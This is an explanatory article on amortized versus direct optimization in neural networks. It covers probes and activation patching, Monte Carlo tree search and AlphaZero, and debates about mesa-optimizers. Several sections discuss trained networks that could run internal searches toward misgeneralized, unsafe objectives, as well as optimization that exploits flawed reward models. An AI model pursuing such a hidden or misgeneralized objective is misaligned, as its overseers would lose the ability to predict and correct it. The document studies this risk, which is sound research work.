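# Stored solutions and internal search in trained neural networks

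## Policies, planning and how networks are trained

A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behavior comes from numbers adjusted during training rather than rules that a programmer wrote. It can choose good actions either by applying a general rule learned in training or by searching internally, comparing possible courses of action for the problem at hand. Researchers in machine learning and AI safety study the difference because the two kinds of network may behave differently in situations that training did not cover.

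Two different solvers could choose the first turn in a grid maze with one exit. The first is a network trained on a million other mazes. It receives the layout and outputs "left" because turning left has usually led to the exit in mazes that look like this one. The second is a short program that has not been trained on any mazes. It follows each corridor on the map, backs out of dead ends and, once it finds a route to the exit, returns the first turn on that route, which is also "left". Solutions like the network's are called *amortized* because the computation behind them is done in advance and spread over many mazes. The program has to search again for every new maze.

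A network is a very flexible kind of function, so training could in principle produce one whose internal arithmetic amounts to the program's exploration. A trained network's moves alone do not show which of the two solvers it is, since both solvers turn left. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines an optimizer by the algorithm it runs internally rather than by its behavior. The paper gives the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle but runs no optimization, because the optimization was done by the person who designed it.

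A maze also illustrates why they care. Suppose that training rewards a network for reaching doors, and every door in the training mazes happens to be red. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the network may go to a blue door, or it may reliably go to the red objects. If it finds its route by internal search, it will apply all its skill at navigating unfamiliar mazes to reaching the wrong target. Hubinger and colleagues named a trained network that runs its own search a *mesa-optimizer*.

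### Weights, activations and training

The *weights* of a network are the numbers that training adjusts. Its *activations* are the numbers that it computes from one particular input. The computation runs through a series of layers. In the simplest case a layer takes a list of activations $h$ and produces the next list,

$$h' = g(Wh + b),$$

where $W$ and $b$ hold weights and $g$ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. One run from input to output is a *forward pass*. For the maze network the input is the grid, coded as numbers, and the output is four scores, one for each direction.

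After training, a network's weights stay the same for every maze, so anything specific to the current maze, including a route through it, has to show up in the activations. This is why researchers look for plans in the activations.

A network with twenty layers performs twenty steps in sequence, however hard the maze is. A *recurrent* network can perform more steps with the same layers by applying them repeatedly and carrying its activations from one round to the next. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines one such network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The version in the paper has three layers and runs them three times for each move.

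Language models, and some chess networks, are *transformers*. A transformer keeps a list of activations, the *residual stream*, for each position in its input, such as a piece of a word or a square of the board. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information between positions, others called MLPs process each position separately, and both add their results to the stream. A language model uses one forward pass to produce each new piece of text, or *token*.

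Training starts from random weights and a *loss*, a number that is high when the network's outputs are bad. *Gradient descent* computes how the loss $L$ would change if each weight moved slightly, and then moves all the weights $\theta$ a small step downhill:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta).$$

Here $\eta$ sets the step size. Training repeats this step many times on different examples. Training is itself an optimization over possible weights, and it produces one network. The loss usually depends only on the network's outputs, so a stored rule and an internal search that yield the same moves get the same loss.

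In *supervised learning*, the examples come with correct answers. *Imitation learning* is supervised learning in which the answers are an expert's actions. For example, one could run the exploring program on a million mazes, record its first turns and train a network to reproduce them. The program searches, but the network does not necessarily search too, since it was trained only on the program's conclusions. Language models are first trained by a similar method, in which the correct answer is the next token of an existing text.

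*Reinforcement learning* needs no answers, only a score. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets it out as a loop. An agent has an internal state and a *policy* $\pi$, a rule that maps this state to an action. The environment returns an observation, the agent updates its state, and the loop starts again. The aim is a policy with the highest expected total reward,

$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

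where $R(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. For a maze the reward might be 1 at the exit and 0 elsewhere. $V_\pi$ is the *value* of the starting state: what the agent can expect to collect from there if it follows $\pi$.

The term "policy" covers any method an agent uses to choose an action in a given state, from a table with one entry for every state to a procedure that explores a thousand routes before each step.

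### Agents with and without a model

Reinforcement learning textbooks make a distinction that resembles the one between the two maze solvers. In this field, a *model* predicts the next state and reward that an action will lead to. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes model-based learning as estimating a model from data and then planning with it. Model-free methods learn good actions, or the values of actions, directly from experience, without estimating a model. The same work also classifies an algorithm as model-free if it needs substantially less memory than a full model of the environment would.

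An agent can plan with a model at two times. In *decision-time planning*, it evaluates possible futures when it has to act and takes the most promising action. In *background planning*, it uses the model to improve itself between encounters with the real environment. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sorts existing methods this way and gives the game-playing system MuZero as an example of decision-time planning. Background planning can produce a stored rule, which the agent may later follow without doing any planning when it acts.

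A model-free agent might be able to plan when it acts. "Model-free" means only that its designers supplied no explicit model and no planning procedure that uses one. A large enough network might still learn through gradient descent to predict the consequences of actions somewhere in its activations, even if no part of it is labeled a model. Bush and colleagues therefore dropped the requirement of an explicit model when they asked whether their Sokoban network plans. They required that an agent form *plans*, meaning sequences of possible future actions, that it evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and that the plans influence what it does.

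### Tree search in a maze with three corridors

*Search* here means generating several candidate plans or outputs, evaluating them and choosing the best. A tree is the natural way to lay out the candidates. The present state is the root, and each action is a branch to a new state, which has branches of its own. The full tree for chess or Go is far too big to explore, so a search can explore only selected branches.

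*Monte Carlo tree search* makes that choice from statistics that it gathers as it goes. Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues (2021), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search*, describe four phases, which the algorithm repeats until its time runs out:

1. Selection: walk down from the root through the part of the tree already in memory.
2. Expansion: add a new state to the tree.
3. Simulation: play on at random from there to the end.
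4. Backpropagation: pass the result back up the path and update the averages.

During selection the algorithm tries each action once, and after that takes the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}.$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the average result so far of taking action $a$ in state $s$, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the state, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the action has been tried there. The square-root term is a bonus for rarely tried actions. $C$ sets the weight of this bonus, and $\sqrt{2}$ is the usual starting value when results lie between 0 and 1.

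Suppose a maze opens with three corridors, each ending in a fork. The left-hand fork leads to two dead ends, each worth 0. The middle fork leads to the exit, worth 1, and a dead end, worth 0. Both branches of the right-hand fork lead out by a long detour, worth 0.6. The middle corridor is the best move, but a program that only averaged random runs would choose the right-hand one, because random turns average 0.5 in the middle and 0.6 on the right.

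The first three iterations try each corridor once. Say that the random run straight ahead hits the dead end. The bonus is now 1.48 for every corridor, so the right one leads with 2.08 and gets the fourth iteration, and then the fifth. By that point its bonus has shrunk and its total is 1.64, against 1.79 for each of the corridors that the search has neglected. The search goes back to them. Say that the sixth iteration goes straight ahead and adds the branch with the exit to the tree. The counts then develop like this:

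| Iterations | Left: tries, average | Straight: tries, average | Right: tries, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0.60 |
| 5 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 3, 0.60 |
| 8 | 2, 0 | 3, 0.33 | 3, 0.60 |
| 14 | 2, 0 | 6, 0.67 | 6, 0.60 |

The average for the middle corridor rises because the algorithm applies the same formula at the fork inside it, and this steers later visits to the exit. After fourteen iterations, the algorithm returns the action with the best average, which is now going straight ahead.

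Systems such as AlphaGo combine this procedure with neural networks. *Beyond Games* (2023) reviews variants that replace the random simulation with an evaluation phase, which estimates how good a new state is. A trained network can make this estimate. In these systems, people wrote the search program, which calls the network repeatedly. Without that program, the network outputs a move or an estimate in one forward pass. Finding out whether anything like a search happens within that pass requires examining the network's internals.

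### Reading activations with linear probes

A *linear probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations while they leave the network itself unchanged. It has the form

$$\hat{y} = g(W_{\text{probe}}\,h + b_{\text{probe}}),$$

where $h$ is the list of activations at some layer and $\hat{y}$ is a guess about some property of the input. Alain and Bengio introduced the tool in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), to measure how easily a simple classifier could read off the right answer at each depth. It got steadily easier toward the output.

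For the maze network, one could collect activations from thousands of mazes, label each square by whether the network later moved through it, and train a probe to predict the label. If the probe does well on new mazes, the activations contain information about the future route that a weighted sum can extract.

That finding is weaker than it sounds, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways to over-read it. The later layers may never use the information. The probe may have picked up something merely correlated with the property, as word frequency is with part of speech. Or the probe may be computing the property itself, since a powerful enough classifier could solve the maze from a faithful copy of the picture, which the early layers may hold.

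One check for this last problem is a *control task*, in which researchers assign the labels at random and train the probe again. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If selectivity is low, the probe's success is weak evidence about the network. Bush and colleagues used a different baseline, training the same kind of probe on the raw puzzle instead of the activations. This comparison is perhaps more informative for questions about planning, which concern how much of the route the network has worked out beyond what is already evident in the puzzle.

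A failed probe is also weak evidence that a network lacks the information. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites work in which a nonlinear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear ones. The information was present, but in a form that linear probes recover less well. A stronger probe may compute the answer itself instead of extracting it from the network, so no choice of probe avoids both errors.

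### Changing activations

Researchers test whether a network uses a piece of information by changing that information inside the network and observing the output. The crudest method, *ablation*, overwrites some activations with zeros or with their average over many inputs. If the behavior breaks, those activations mattered. But the same activations can encode many facts at once, and ablation removes them all, so the behavior may have broken because the network lost something other than the information being tested.

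*Activation patching* is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum sentence while overwriting the activations at one location in the network with the saved ones. The experimenter measures how far the answer moves from "Rome" toward "Paris", and repeats the test for each location of interest. The two sentences share their grammar and subject matter, so any effect must come from the difference between the landmarks. Patching from an Italian version of the sentence would instead locate where the model stores the language of the prompt. For mazes, the natural pair is two layouts that differ by a single wall, placed so that the correct first turn changes.

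Patching activations from a run that shows the behavior into one that does not tests whether they are *sufficient* to restore it, while patching in the other direction tests whether they are *necessary* to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit to show that the two tests can give different results. If a component C responds only when A and B are both active, restoring A alone does not restore the behavior, but disrupting A alone breaks it. If either A or B is enough, the results reverse. Real networks contain this kind of redundancy. In some language models, when researchers disable an attention head, a backup head takes over much of its job, so the original looks less important than it was.

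In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), Zhang and Nanda found that different ways of corrupting the input and scoring the output could lead to different conclusions about the same model. They suspect that some corruptions put a model into states it never enters in normal use.

In *steering*, researchers add a vector to the activations during a run, $\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The vector $v$ can be the average difference between activations in two conditions, or it can be taken directly from the weights of a probe. For example, if a probe finds a direction that indicates the route goes left, adding that direction where the route went right should send the network left. If it does, the network very likely uses the information the probe found, although Barez and colleagues caution that a steering vector can work through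 unintended pathways and may fail on other inputs.

A plan is *causally represented* if it passes both tests: a probe can read it from the activations, and editing it there changes what the network does. Passing them does not establish how the network produced the plan. A network that had learned a typical route for each familiar type of maze, and produced it in a single step, would pass both tests without comparing any routes. To show search, researchers would also have to find candidate routes that appeared in the activations and were then replaced by others, along with some evaluation that decided between them.

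## Amortized and direct optimization

The maze network and the exploring program both look for a good route, but they do the work at different times. Write $x$ for a maze, $y$ for a route through it and $L(y;x)$ for the cost of that route, say its length plus a large penalty for missing the exit. *Direct optimization* looks for the cheapest route when the maze arrives:

$$y^*(x) = \arg\min_y L(y;x),$$

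where "arg min" means the $y$ that makes $L$ smallest. *Amortized optimization* minimizes over the weights $\theta$ of a network $f_\theta$ instead, and does so once, in advance:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p(x)}\left[L(f_\theta(x);x)\right].$$

Here $p(x)$ is the distribution of training mazes, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. Shu (2017) wrote the training objective in this form in *amortized optimization*. The answer to a new maze is then $f_{\theta^*}(x)$, computed in one forward pass without minimization. If training goes well, $f_{\theta^*}(x)$ is close to $y^*(x)$ for mazes like those in $p(x)$. The objective does not constrain what the network does with other mazes.

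Direct optimization is broader than search, because a program can also optimize directly by repeatedly adjusting one candidate to lower $L$, without comparing alternatives. Both methods usually stop at a good solution rather than the best one.

### Variational inference

The word "amortized" came into machine learning from statistics. Suppose a statistician has an image $x$ of a handwritten digit and wants to infer hidden causes $z$, such as the slant and thickness of the strokes. The exact answer is the *posterior* $p(z\mid x)$, the probability of each possible cause given the image. Computing it usually requires an intractable sum over all possible causes.

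Variational inference turns this into an optimization problem. The statistician picks a simple family of distributions $q(z;\lambda)$, for instance bell curves with their centers and widths given by $\lambda$, and looks for the $\lambda$ that maximizes

$$\text{ELBO}(\lambda;x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z;\lambda)}\left[\log p(x\mid z)\right] - D_{\text{KL}}\left(q(z;\lambda)\,\|\,p(z)\right).$$

The first term is high when causes drawn from $q$ explain the image well. The second measures how much $q$ differs from $p(z)$, the statistician's assumptions before seeing the image. The quantity is called the "evidence lower bound" (ELBO) because it never exceeds $\log p(x)$.

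A direct method solves for $\lambda$ again for each image. The variational autoencoder, introduced by Kingma and Welling, instead trains a network called an encoder to output $\lambda$ from the image. In *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, Amos (2022) compared the speed of the two approaches on a standard set of handwritten digits. The encoder processed 1,024 images in 0.4 milliseconds, while gradient-based optimization from scratch took about 8 seconds to reach solutions of the same quality. The encoder's $\lambda$ can still be worse than the best $\lambda$ for a particular image, a shortfall called the *amortization gap*.

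### Full and semi-amortization

Amos divides amortized models by whether they evaluate the objective $L$ when they run. A *fully amortized* model maps the problem to a solution without evaluating $L$. Most reinforcement learning policies are fully amortized. If $Q(s,a)$ estimates the total reward that follows action $a$ in state $s$, the best action is $\arg\max_a Q(s,a)$, and a policy can learn to output this action without evaluating $Q$ at run time. For a simulated humanoid with 17 joint torques, a trained policy was about 1,000 times faster than optimizing the torques from scratch in every state.

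A *semi-amortized* model does have access to the objective, and typically uses it to refine a first guess. In the simplest version it takes $K$ gradient steps on the solution itself:

$$\hat y^{\,t} = \hat y^{\,t-1} - \alpha \nabla_y L(\hat y^{\,t-1};x), \qquad t = 1,\dots,K.$$

Training might set the starting guess $\hat y^{\,0}$, the step size $\alpha$, or the whole update rule. If $L = (y - y^*)^2$ and $\alpha = 1/4$, each step halves the error, so three steps reduce an initial error of 0.8 to 0.1. On an unfamiliar problem, the initial error might be 8. Three steps would reduce it to 1 and further steps would reduce it more, while a fully amortized network would still have an error of 8.

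The network can be trained on the cost $L$ itself, as in the formula at the start of this section, or fitted to solutions $y^*(x)$ computed beforehand, by minimizing $\mathbb{E}\,\|y^*(x) - f_\theta(x)\|^2$. Imitation learning often does the latter. Fitting to solutions has trouble when a problem has several good ones. If a robot can pass an obstacle equally well by steering to $-1$ or $+1$, and the examples contain both equally often, the prediction with the smallest squared error is 0, which steers the robot straight into the obstacle. Training on the cost avoids this, but it can get stuck in poor local minima.

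According to Amos, amortization works best on a narrow range of problems whose solutions change smoothly from one to the next, and where approximate answers are good enough. It does not make intractable problems tractable. When checking an answer takes little computation, as it does for a route through a maze, a system can test the network's output and pass the failures to a slower solver.

### Learned updates

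Mittal, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Amortized Inference*, built models that fall between a single forward pass and a conventional optimizer. Each of their problems is a small learning task, consisting of some labeled examples and a new item to label. A direct method would train a fresh classifier on the examples. A fully amortized one would have a transformer read the examples and the new item and predict the label in one pass. Their method applies a trained transformer $r_\gamma$ repeatedly, each time to its current prediction and another batch of examples $\mathcal{B}$:

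$$\hat y^{(i+1)} = r_\gamma\left([x, \hat y^{(i)}],\, \mathcal{B}^{(i)}\right).$$

The transformer was trained only to make each single step an improvement. On new classification tasks built from photographs, the error was 43.0% after one step, 13.3% after five and 12.3% after ten. Some of that gain probably comes from more data rather than more computation, since each step uses another batch of examples.

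More steps did not always help. In another version, the transformer produced the weights of a simple linear classifier. When the transformer received only examples, the classifier's error on the photograph tasks rose from 90.8% after one step to 93.2% after ten. When it received gradients of the loss instead, the error fell from 88.5% to 83.4%.

The version that refines a prediction improves its answer step by step, as an optimizer would, but it never computes a loss when it runs, so by Amos's definition it is fully amortized. The version with gradients is semi-amortized. Neither version is a search, because neither compares alternatives, so a network can improve its answer step by step without searching.

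### When amortizing pays

Suppose that a search takes 10 seconds per problem and a forward pass takes 0.01 seconds. Preparing the network requires a million solved examples, which cost $10^7$ seconds of search, and then $10^6$ seconds of training. That is about 127 days of computation before the network answers anything. Each use then saves 9.99 seconds, so the investment breaks even after

$$n = \frac{10^7 + 10^6}{10 - 0.01} \approx 1.1 \text{ million uses}.$$

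After ten million problems, searching would have taken just over three years, and the network about 128 days in total.

Making the network faster would hardly change the break-even point, which would still be 1.1 million uses if a forward pass took no time. Most of the upfront time goes into solving the training examples. Training on $L$ does not need solved examples, and if it also took $10^6$ seconds, the network would break even after about 100,000 uses.

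The calculation is valid only if the network's answers are as good as the search's and the problems stay similar, and often neither is true. Amos notes that learning the model can take more computation than solving the original problems would have.

### Millidge's argument about safety

In *Deconfusing direct vs amortized optimization*, Millidge (2022) applied the distinction to AI safety. He argued that direct and amortized optimizers would improve and fail in different ways, so people worried about advanced AI should specify which kind they mean.

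A later version of the essay, *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation*, compares the two kinds of optimizer given unlimited compute. A direct optimizer would find the best solution. An amortized optimizer would learn the best possible estimate of which solutions are likely, given its training data. If the maze network learned from the routes of people who sometimes take wrong turns, then with unlimited compute it would reproduce those wrong turns exactly as often as people make them.

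Direct and amortized optimizers also generalize differently. A chess program that uses tree search needs only the rules and enough compute, and can find moves unlike any it has played. An amortized player would need to see millions of games, and in an unfamiliar position it depends on how well its network extrapolates. Millidge doubts that neural networks extrapolate very far. One of his examples is asking a language model for a textbook from 2100 that solves AI alignment. No such book is in the training data, so a better model of the data would only imitate more accurately how people today imagine the book.

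He concludes that amortized systems are probably safer. With a powerful direct optimizer, safety depends entirely on getting the objective right, whereas designers of an amortized system can also choose its data. He expects an amortized system's behavior in new situations to stay close to its earlier behavior, with fewer sudden jumps in ability. If unsafe actions are rare in the data, they should also be rare in a better model's behavior, leaving faulty generalization as the main danger. He guesses that advanced AI will be a mostly amortized hybrid, but says he is highly uncertain. He also grants that training might produce a direct optimizer inside an amortized network, in which case these expectations could fail.

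Reinforcement learning, where the objective is often a learned estimate with errors, gives some support to the worry about direct optimizers. Amos warns that a stronger optimizer can exploit those errors by finding actions whose estimated value is too high and which do worse in the real system. Fully amortized policies can also have this problem if they fit the estimate too closely early in training, but it is worse for iterative policies.

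### Replies to Millidge

One comment on the later version objected that any task can be phrased as modeling a distribution. For example, someone could run a direct solver on a huge set of mazes and record its answers. A network that modeled this dataset perfectly would make the same moves as the solver on those mazes. So a system is not harmless merely because it models a distribution. The commenter thought Millidge had confused how current networks happen to generalize with what machine learning can produce in principle.

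Another reader replied that the restriction must mean something, since it rules out the textbook from 2100. That seems right for a model that only imitates a fixed collection of text. But the limit comes from the collection, and developers now also train language models with reinforcement learning, which can reward a successful answer that nobody has written before. Millidge's case for safety therefore depends on what the data contains and how the network extrapolates from it, and is weaker as a claim about amortized systems in general.

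His claim about unlimited compute has a similar problem. A commenter pointed out that extra compute in reinforcement learning mostly goes into gathering more experience. With unlimited experience, the data would include the unwanted solutions that a direct optimizer would have found, and removing them might be as hard as keeping a search from finding them. The training formula supports this objection. A network flexible enough to represent any function minimizes the average cost by minimizing the cost of each problem separately, so on the training distribution it converges to $y^*(x)$, the direct optimizer's answer. The two methods differ in the way Millidge describes when the network learns from a fixed set of imperfect solutions.

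The weakest part is his suggestion that one could characterize an amortized system's behavior in unfamiliar situations before deploying it. He bases this on scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss falls as its size and training data grow. As a commenter noted, it is unclear whether laws fitted to familiar data also hold for unfamiliar data, and nobody can list all the unfamiliar situations in advance.

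Direct and amortized optimization differ somewhat even when they share an objective. Developers of language models often train a reward model, a network that scores answers roughly as people would. They can optimize for its score directly, by generating many answers and keeping the highest-scoring one, or amortize the optimization, by training the language model until a single answer tends to score well. One commenter cited research on optimizing too strongly for an imperfect reward model's score, which found that the results follow different mathematical curves for the two methods. This is evidence of a real difference, but it does not show that the amortized method is safe.

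### AlphaZero's training loop

Many systems combine the two methods. Amos describes guided policy search, a robotics method in which a planner solves control problems and a policy learns to reproduce the solutions. In POPLIN, a learned policy proposes a sequence of actions and a planner improves it. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, runs both steps in a loop, with search improving on the policy's proposals and the policy learning to reproduce the results.

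Its network takes a position $s$ and outputs a probability $P(s,a)$ for each move, along with an estimate $v$ of the game's result. The program then runs a Monte Carlo tree search in which $v$ takes the place of the random simulation, and each step down the tree follows the move with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + C\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

As before, $Q$ is the average result so far and $N$ counts visits. The difference is that the bonus now depends on $P$, so the search spends most of its time on moves the network already favors. The share of visits that each move receives, $\pi(a)$, serves as an improved set of move probabilities. The program picks its moves from these, plays both sides until the game ends with result $z$, and trains the network to lower

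$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\log P(s,a),$$

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term pulls the estimate toward the actual result, and the second pulls the network's move probabilities toward those of the search. The updated network then guides the next round of searches.

In the maze with three corridors, the network might begin with probabilities of 0.3 for left, 0.3 for straight ahead and 0.4 for right. If 100 iterations of search visit these corridors 6, 72 and 22 times, training then moves the probabilities toward 0.06, 0.72 and 0.22. The next search favors the middle corridor from the start and can spend more of its time on what lies beyond it.

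Millidge classes such systems as direct optimizers at their core that make heavy use of amortization. These systems also complicate his expectation that amortized behavior will stay close to earlier behavior. AlphaZero's policy learns by imitation throughout training, but it imitates a search that usually plays better than the policy alone, and its training data improves with every round. AlphaZero reached superhuman play without copying any human games.

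### Habit and planning in people

Psychologists study a similar mixture in people and call its two parts model-free and model-based learning. In a well-known experiment that Daw and colleagues published in 2011, participants choose between two symbols. Each symbol usually leads to its own second screen but sometimes to the other one, and a further choice on either screen may win money.

The informative trials are those in which someone wins after an unusual transition. A person acting from habit would choose the same symbol again, because a win followed it. A person who plans would switch to the other symbol, since that one leads more often to the screen where the money was. Participants' choices showed both tendencies. Otto and colleagues later found that people relied more on habit while doing a second mental task.

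Millidge interprets this literature as showing that people use both kinds of optimization. They mostly amortize when a task is familiar or they are distracted, and they can plan when a task is new and they have the energy for it. In the hybrid systems he discusses, designers decide beforehand where to use the learned part, such as to propose moves or estimate values, whereas people seem able to shift between habit and planning as the task demands.

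## Selection, control and the definition of a learned optimizer

AlphaZero's search is easy to find because programmers wrote it. To decide whether a trained network has learned a search of its own, researchers need a definition that applies to a network's internals. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an *optimizer* if it searches internally through a space of possible outputs, plans, policies or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents.

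The exploring program from the maze fits this definition. It searches through routes, and its objective is the line of code that checks whether a route reaches the exit. Gradient descent also fits, since it searches for weights with a low loss. If gradient descent produces a network that fits too, there are two optimizers. The training process is the *base optimizer*, which chooses among networks by the *base objective*. The network is the *mesa-optimizer*, and the criterion its search uses is the *mesa-objective*. Programmers specify the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever happened to produce good performance in training.

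"Mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network, not to an agent inside it. The paper's illustration is TreeQN, a network whose designers built a tree search over predicted states into its computation. A network without a built-in search could in principle learn a similar one.

### Why a bottle cap is not an optimizer

Daniel Filan, in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, gave two counterexamples to an alternative definition based on effects, under which a system optimizes a quantity if that quantity is much higher than it would be without the system. By this definition, a bottle cap optimizes for water in the bottle. Some definitions avoid this case by excluding anything that is simpler to describe as a rigid object, so he added his liver as a harder case. A liver is complicated, and he would earn no money without it, but it seems wrong to say that his liver is optimizing his bank balance.

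A later essay by Filan, *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, describes the opposite error, in which a real optimizer fails the test. Suppose a maze-solving program has a backup that would find the same route if the program failed. Removing the program would not change the outcome, even though the program searched for the route.

Filan wanted a definition that someone could check against a system's code without running it, since one purpose of spotting an optimizer is to avoid running a dangerous one. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger gave two further reasons for looking inside. First, a network that searches and a network that has learned many rules of thumb can behave identically in training but differently in new situations. Second, when several networks would do equally well in training, which one gradient descent finds depends on internal properties such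 as simplicity, so estimating how often training produces optimizers requires knowing what an optimizer looks like inside.

Filan, the interviewer, objected that gradient descent mostly responds to behavior, and that researchers knew so little about networks' internals that behavior might be easier to predict. Hubinger agreed that little was known about the internals. When Filan asked how often trained networks are mesa-optimizers, Hubinger said he had no idea, because nobody could look inside them well enough to tell, but he guessed that most were not.

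### Objectives inferred from behavior

An observer can attribute an objective to a system that does not contain one. Hubinger and colleagues call this the *behavioral objective* and define it as the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Inverse reinforcement learning works backward from an agent's actions to a reward function that would explain them. One difficulty is that some reward function always fits. For any policy $\pi$, one can write down

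$$R(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

and the policy maximizes it perfectly. In this sense a bottle cap is ideal at behaving like a bottle cap.

Even when a simple objective usefully describes a system's behavior, that is weak evidence that the system searches internally. Hubinger's example on AXRP was OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at a professional level and looked as if it was trying to win. He guessed that it was mostly a collection of heuristics with no coherent objective inside, and that it looked that way because training had kept the heuristics that won games.

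A researcher who finds something like an objective in a network's activations still has to work out what the rest of the network does with it. Filan described a badly written maze program in which a variable called "my_utility" holds the length of a path and a function called "my_maximizer" actually minimizes whatever it receives. The program finds the shortest path, but anyone who could see only the names would conclude that the program looks for the longest path. Hubinger answered that the mesa-objective is the negative of the variable's value, because that is what the program's search maximizes.

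The paper is ultimately concerned with systems that push the world toward a coherent but unsafe objective. It assumes that search gives a system enough structure to have such an objective, but concedes in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for having one.

### Selection and control

Abram Demski, who had suggested the bottle cap example to Filan, thought the definition left out too much. In *Selection vs Control* (2019), he argued that people use "optimizer" for two different things. *Selection* means trying many options, getting feedback on each and outputting one. For example, an algorithm that searches for good network weights loses nothing but time by trying bad ones, because only the final output matters.

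*Control* means steering along a single path, with no chance to retry. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which uses its sensors to correct its course during its only flight. An observer can measure how well a selection process optimizes by comparing its output with a random option from the same space. But the missile's alternatives are flights that never happened, so the observer has to decide which of them to compare with the actual flight.

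Demski then went through five systems to see where something like agency begins:

| System | Senses and reacts | Explicit target | Model of its surroundings | Internal search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Usually | No | No |
| Plant | Yes | None apparent | None apparent | No |
| Guided missile | Yes | Yes | Simple | Probably not |
| Chess program | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

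Ordinary thermostats store the target temperature, but a device with many sensors and actuators could regulate a room's temperature without any single part that represents the target. Plants resemble a very complex version of such a device and achieve complicated goals in complicated environments.

The missile is the most awkward case for the 2019 definition. It can track its target in a simple model of the world and compute its course from a formula, though Demski was not sure how actual missiles work. A missile that works this way represents an objective and acts to achieve it, but has no mesa-objective because it never compares options. Only the chess program meets the definition, because it considers many moves and evaluates each one.

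Demski thinks systems start to seem like agents somewhere before the chess program. Later writers call a trained network that steers like the missile a *mesa-controller*. Such a network might be powerful and badly misaligned even if it does no search.

One of Hubinger's co-authors replied that the team had concentrated on selection because a selector's behavior seems more coherent on unfamiliar inputs. A selector will still pick something that scores well on its objective, whereas a controller seems more likely to stop working. The co-author had little confidence in this argument, and added that a behavioral definition would be better, since behavior does the damage, but the team had not managed to find one.

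### Four attempts to draw the line

Demski's two clusters differ in several ways, and he tried each difference as a possible definition. One difference is the quality of feedback, but it does not reliably separate selection from control. A selection process can evaluate any option, while a controller gets full feedback only when it is too late to change anything. If each evaluation takes more resources, a search can make fewer of them, and in the extreme it has to output a single untested option, much as a controller does. Gradient descent and chess programs are clearly selection, even though gradient descent usually works with noisy estimates of the loss and chess programs cannot measure the quality of a move directly, and a thermostat would still be a controller if its thermometer were perfect.

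A reader objected to the suggestion that control is used when search requires too many resources. If a hot tub is too cold, nobody needs to try different patterns of switching the heater on and off, because leaving it on is obviously best. The reader saw search as the fallback for people who have not worked out how their actions affect the result. Demski replied that search also needs knowledge, and that it works best in games like chess, where the rules are known perfectly but the best move is still hard to calculate.

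Another difference is that looking at one option in a search does not make the others better or worse, while a controller's actions change what it can do next. The *multi-armed bandit* is a counterexample. A gambler faces several slot machines with unknown average payouts, and pulling a lever does not change any of the machines. The gambler is selecting by this criterion, but Demski counts the problem as control because the gambler keeps the winnings and losses from every pull.

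So perhaps selection is *offline* optimization and control is *online* optimization. In offline optimization, only the final output matters, so a training run may produce useless networks for a million steps as long as the last one is good. Online optimization has to go acceptably well throughout. Demski found this the best of his definitions, but thought it did not fit evolution by natural selection, which is selection yet seems more like an online process. Some readers doubted that evolution is a good example of selection, because its feedback is noisy, it cannot go back to earlier options, and it has no final output. If they are right, evolution is not a counterexample, and the criterion looks stronger than Demski thought.

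His last candidate is that selection describes what goes on inside a system, while control describes how well it does from the outside. But people can look at either kind of system in either way. They can view a selection process such as a training algorithm from outside, by asking how its final network will perform on new data, or a controller from inside, by looking for its beliefs and goals. Selection and control might therefore be two kinds of analysis instead of two kinds of system. Demski was still somewhat confused about the matter at the end of the essay.

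### Searches inside controllers and controllers inside searches

A network that plays a game does a controller's job, because each move is final. The 2019 definition concerns whether the network also selects internally before it moves. According to Demski, the best known way to build a very powerful controller is to give it an internal search and a model of the environment for the search to use.

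The search and the controller can then succeed or fail separately. A maze program with an outdated map may find the best route on the map and walk into a new wall. It succeeds as a selector because it chooses the best option in its model, but fails as a controller because it does not get out of the maze.

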